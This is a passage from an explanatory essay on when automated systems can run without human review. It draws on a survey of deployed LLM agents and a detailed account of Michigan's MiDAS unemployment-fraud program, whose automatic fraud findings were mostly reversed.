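It matters most when the plan turns out to be wrong. Axiom's work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Suppose 40 later theorems use a statement that is false for one small group. Someone has to decide whether to add an exception, which could break some of the 40 proofs. Lean can find the failures, and a script can hand them to agents, as Bun's scripts did with compiler errors. Choosing the new statement takes more judgement, since a slightly different exception might keep all 40 proofs working. An agent or a person could make that choice,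 but someone has to tell the agents working on the other theorems about it.

People helped direct both projects, so we can't tell from the totals of 24 and 11 days how much of the coordination came from people, how much from agents and how much from ordinary code. The agents also relied heavily on earlier mathematicians, whose published proofs set out the intermediate theorems and how they fit together. A script can take much of the order of the work from such a proof. An open problem has no plan to follow, so one model working on it alone may need more freedom to choose its direction than dozens of agents working from a published proof, even though the dozens need far more coordination.

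We can't tell from the number of agents how much they cooperated. In September, OpenAI used 10,000 of them to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which cost millions of dollars. Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, calls this a collective effort, so the agents presumably shared some of their work. But 10,000 isolated attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, would produce at least one success more than 99.99% of the time. To find out what the cooperation added, OpenAI would have to give the same problem and the same amount of computing to agents that could not communicate.

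## Fixed systems with human review and without it

Many companies that used language models in 2025 fixed the order of the steps but still kept people in the process. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 systems with real users and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover the 86 respondents with systems in full use or a pilot phase. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so the models were at least a year older than today's.

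The study uses "agent" loosely. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers set the sequence of tasks beforehand, and the model had some freedom only within each task, much as in TDFlow.

Fifteen of the 20 systems don't have to answer immediately, and some process their requests hourly or overnight, so their timing doesn't require a person to be present. Seven of the 15 still include human review, while five run in the background and three mix the two. Only four of the 20 systems lack a structured workflow, so at least three of the seven with human review have one.

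The survey results are consistent with this. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they check results, 74% rely on people. That figure includes checks during development, so it isn't the share of systems with an approval gate.

These numbers probably overstate how closely people watch fixed systems in general, because Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and events about agents. Someone who runs a nightly labelling job with a short script would have had little reason to respond.

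### Why the people stay

The teams' main reason was reliability. A programmer can compile and test code within minutes, but most of the other systems had no quick way to check whether an answer was right. Developers therefore limited what the system could do and had an expert check the result. Six teams let their systems read data but not change anything.

Only one of the 20 systems explored freely. It moves programs to newer versions of Spark, a tool for processing large amounts of data. It works in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy where mistakes do no harm, and automatic tests check its changes before they reach the real code. The system with the most freedom had an unusually good automatic checker, while many systems with fixed steps still needed people. This is only one case, though, and software teams often review code that passes its tests, as Asana's engineer did with every change the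 company's agents made.

One of the fixed systems prepares requests asking health insurers to approve treatment. If a doctor wants a scan of a patient's knee, for example, the system first checks whether the patient's plan covers the scan, then reviews whether it is medically necessary, and finally looks for risks, such as a missing record of earlier treatment. The model decides how to carry out each task but can't skip or add tasks.

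A second model then scores how confident it is in each result. Results with low scores go to an expert, who also checks a random sample of the rest. Pan and colleagues don't say how many results get low scores or how large the sample is. If 200 of 1,000 requests had low scores and the expert also checked 40 of the other 800, at ten minutes each, the review would take 40 hours, compared with about 167 hours for checking all 1,000. Nurses may also look at the results the expert doesn't check, since the study describes such systems as assisting nurses.

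The random sample matters because the scoring model can give high scores to wrong results. If 16 of the 800 high-scoring results (2%) contain a mistake, a sample of 40 will probably include at most one of them. The sample therefore can't protect each patient, but if a change in an insurer's rules made half the results wrong, it would almost certainly reveal the problem. Without the sample, the team might find out only from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals, which is how feedback on this system normally arrives.

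### How a case became fraud in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency removed this sort of review from a much older kind of system. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect and punish benefit fraud. A federal judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", which are branching if-then rules, and had no language model.

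The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the weeks in which a person had claimed benefits. If an employer didn't say which weeks the wages were for, the program spread them evenly over all 13 weeks of the quarter.

Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and honestly claimed $300 a week in benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would assign her $500 of wages for each week, including the eight when she had no job, and flag her claim.

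It then sent her a questionnaire asking whether she had deliberately given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. If she had chosen to receive messages online, she got a generic email that told her to check her account and didn't mention fraud. She had ten days to reply, or 14 if she used the post. If she didn't reply, the program recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. It did the same if she denied any deception but ticked "I needed the money" as her reason.

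MiDAS usually made these decisions at night, then sent the notices itself. In the example, the agency would demand the $2,400 in benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, or $12,000 in all, with 1% interest a month. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the program sent a demand for payment. If she still didn't pay, it had her tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take money from her wages.

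Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims going back up to six years, so it often sent the questionnaire to people who had stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to check their accounts. It also kept sending letters to addresses after the post office had returned earlier ones.

An appeal can substitute for review, but here it depended on the same addresses. If three letters each had an independent 10% chance of getting lost, only one person in 1,000 would miss all three. But if 10% of the addresses are wrong, 100 people in 1,000 will miss the questionnaire, the fraud notice and the demand.

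### What the state found when it looked again

After a lawsuit, the state reviewed its fraud findings from the whole period. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed.

| | Decided by the program | Passed to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
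| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings upheld (calculated) | about 6,000 | about 12,600 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the often-quoted error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, so the final review is the better source.

The number of findings the program made without staff is less clear. The state told the federal court that only about 14.8% of all its fraud findings in the period, or about 10,000, might have been fully automatic. It described more than 20,000 cases as fully automatic in May 2017, and 40,195 in August. One plaintiff's case in the court records shows why the counts differ. An employee typed in some old answers and opened an investigation, and the program closed it about four hours later. Even so, a member of staff swore that she had decided the case.

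The error rate in the table was half as high for cases with human involvement, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Staff also often applied the same logic trees as the program, so they provided little check on bad rules. By May 2017, reviewers had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those cases, the original finding relied on averaging wages over the quarter.

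The state says that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had still received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Reviewers reversed every finding that depended on a missing reply, and nearly every one that depended on averaged wages unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so some people who had cheated probably benefited. The 85% is therefore the share of fraud findings that the state couldn't support, which is the relevant figure for a system that was meant to produce supportable findings.

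### Counting wrong decisions as output

Over 22 months, the program made an average of about 1,800 fraud findings a month in the cases it decided without human review. Throughput counts only acceptable results, so its throughput was about 270 findings a month. Investigators handled just over half as many cases and produced more than twice as many acceptable findings.

The agency didn't save review time either, because staff eventually went through all 62,784 cases. If each took half an hour, that is over 31,000 hours, or about 16 years of work for one person. Reviewing them at the start would have taken about as long. In the human-time formula from the first section, the agency only postponed the review, *v*, and added the repairs, *r*.

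Judges and claimants did some of that extra work. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), citing the state auditor's figures, reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The backlog also included other disputes and had begun to grow before MiDAS started, so MiDAS can't have caused all of it.

Grant Bauserman's case shows how much work a single error could cause. The agency demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He protested on time, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015, the agency reviewed the information he had sent, decided he had been entitled to his benefits, and later returned the money.

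The state refunded $20.8 million after its review. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages as well, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle Bauserman's class action. More than 3,000 people could share in it, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a page from the claimants' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. Together the two sums, which exclude staff time, come to about $41 million, compared with the $52 million Bridge Michigan (2024) gives as the cost of MiDAS. The refunds were money the state should never have taken, so they are a better measure of the harm than of the cost of fixing it.

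The system made automatic decisions for less than two years before the agency turned them off. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years later.

While MiDAS was running, its mistakes could look like success. The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), which links the growth partly to MiDAS. A coding agent that breaks a test creates a problem for its owner, whereas a false fraud finding brought the agency money and at first mostly harmed the person accused.

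### When review can safely go

Removing human review is much safer when an automatic checker tests what matters. Lean can check a proof, and a compiler can check at least part of a program's correctness. Fraud depends on the claimant's intent, which MiDAS could not determine. It could confirm that a form was late, but a late form is weak evidence of lying.

It also helps if the system's actions are easy to undo. A newspaper that finds a mistake in its article labels can run the batch again. Michigan could return a tax refund, but the family would already have gone months without the money. The agency could have used MiDAS to flag cases and draft notices overnight, but held back penalties and collection until someone had looked at the case. Most of the processing would still have run unattended.

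The third condition, that errors are independent, is easier to overlook. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and each has a separate 5% chance of being wrong. It will nearly always make between 30 and 70 mistakes, and a company can plan for that many complaints. Now suppose all 1,000 decisions use one rule, which has a 5% chance of being wrong for everybody. The average is still 50 mistakes, but the system will make either none or 1,000. MiDAS was closer to the second case, because a few rules caused most of the bad findings.

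Errors that share a cause are at least easy to detect. With 85% of the program's findings unsupportable, the chance that ten randomly chosen cases would all be sound is about six in a billion. Even at the investigators' rate of 44%, it is about 0.3%. An examiner could have checked ten cases in a few days by phoning claimants and asking employers for weekly wages. That small sample would have shown the agency that something was badly wrong, as long as the reviewer was free to disagree with the logic trees.

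### Whether fixed rules are safer to leave alone

A defender of fixed pipelines can reply that MiDAS was a bad program whose faults people could have found before it ran. Its rules were written down, so anybody who read them could see that silence would lead to a finding of fraud every time. An agent might handle the first hundred cases well and then treat the next one differently for reasons that nobody could have read in advance. On this view, a fixed system is less dangerous to leave unattended because people can do so much of the checking beforehand.

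The court records support much of this. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. As a defendant, Geskey had an interest in saying so, and the record doesn't make clear when he gave the advice or to which director. But the agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had also suggested a safer design in writing. MiDAS would have recommended decisions for an examiner to review, according to the court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*.

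People did identify the danger from the design, which is consistent with the reply, but the agency went ahead. It wrote the logic trees itself and wanted more fraud findings. CSG had also advised it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. That reluctance made decisions slow and perhaps inconsistent, but it was also a safeguard, and automation removed it. An audit before launch helps only if someone who could stop the launch is willing to act on it.

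Someone reading the rules would also have missed some faults. Government Technology describes a man named Kester who had truthfully reported quitting his job less than two months before MiDAS came online. The agency confirmed this at a hearing and conceded he had committed no fraud. MiDAS apparently had no access to his report. The returned letters were a similar problem, since a rule about missing replies may look reasonable to someone who assumes the letters arrived. A trial on a few hundred old cases, with calls to the people involved, would have been more likely to expose both faults.

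Fixed rules made the damage easier to repair. Once the state accepted that silence doesn't prove fraud, reviewers could overturn every finding based on a claimant's silence. If an agent had decided the same cases, each mistake might have had its own cause, and reviewers would have had to check the agent's reasoning case by case. But an agent might also have read a claimant's explanation or looked for a newer address. Nobody tried one, so there is no evidence from MiDAS on whether fixed rules or an agent would have harmed more people.

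Employees warned the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions turned off around August 2015. The US Department of Labor told her the next month that an automated system may not make such findings, and Michigan later banned fraud findings that rely solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The ban requires a person to take part, but that would have done little for the woman with $6,500 in wages if the person had averaged them over 13 weeks.
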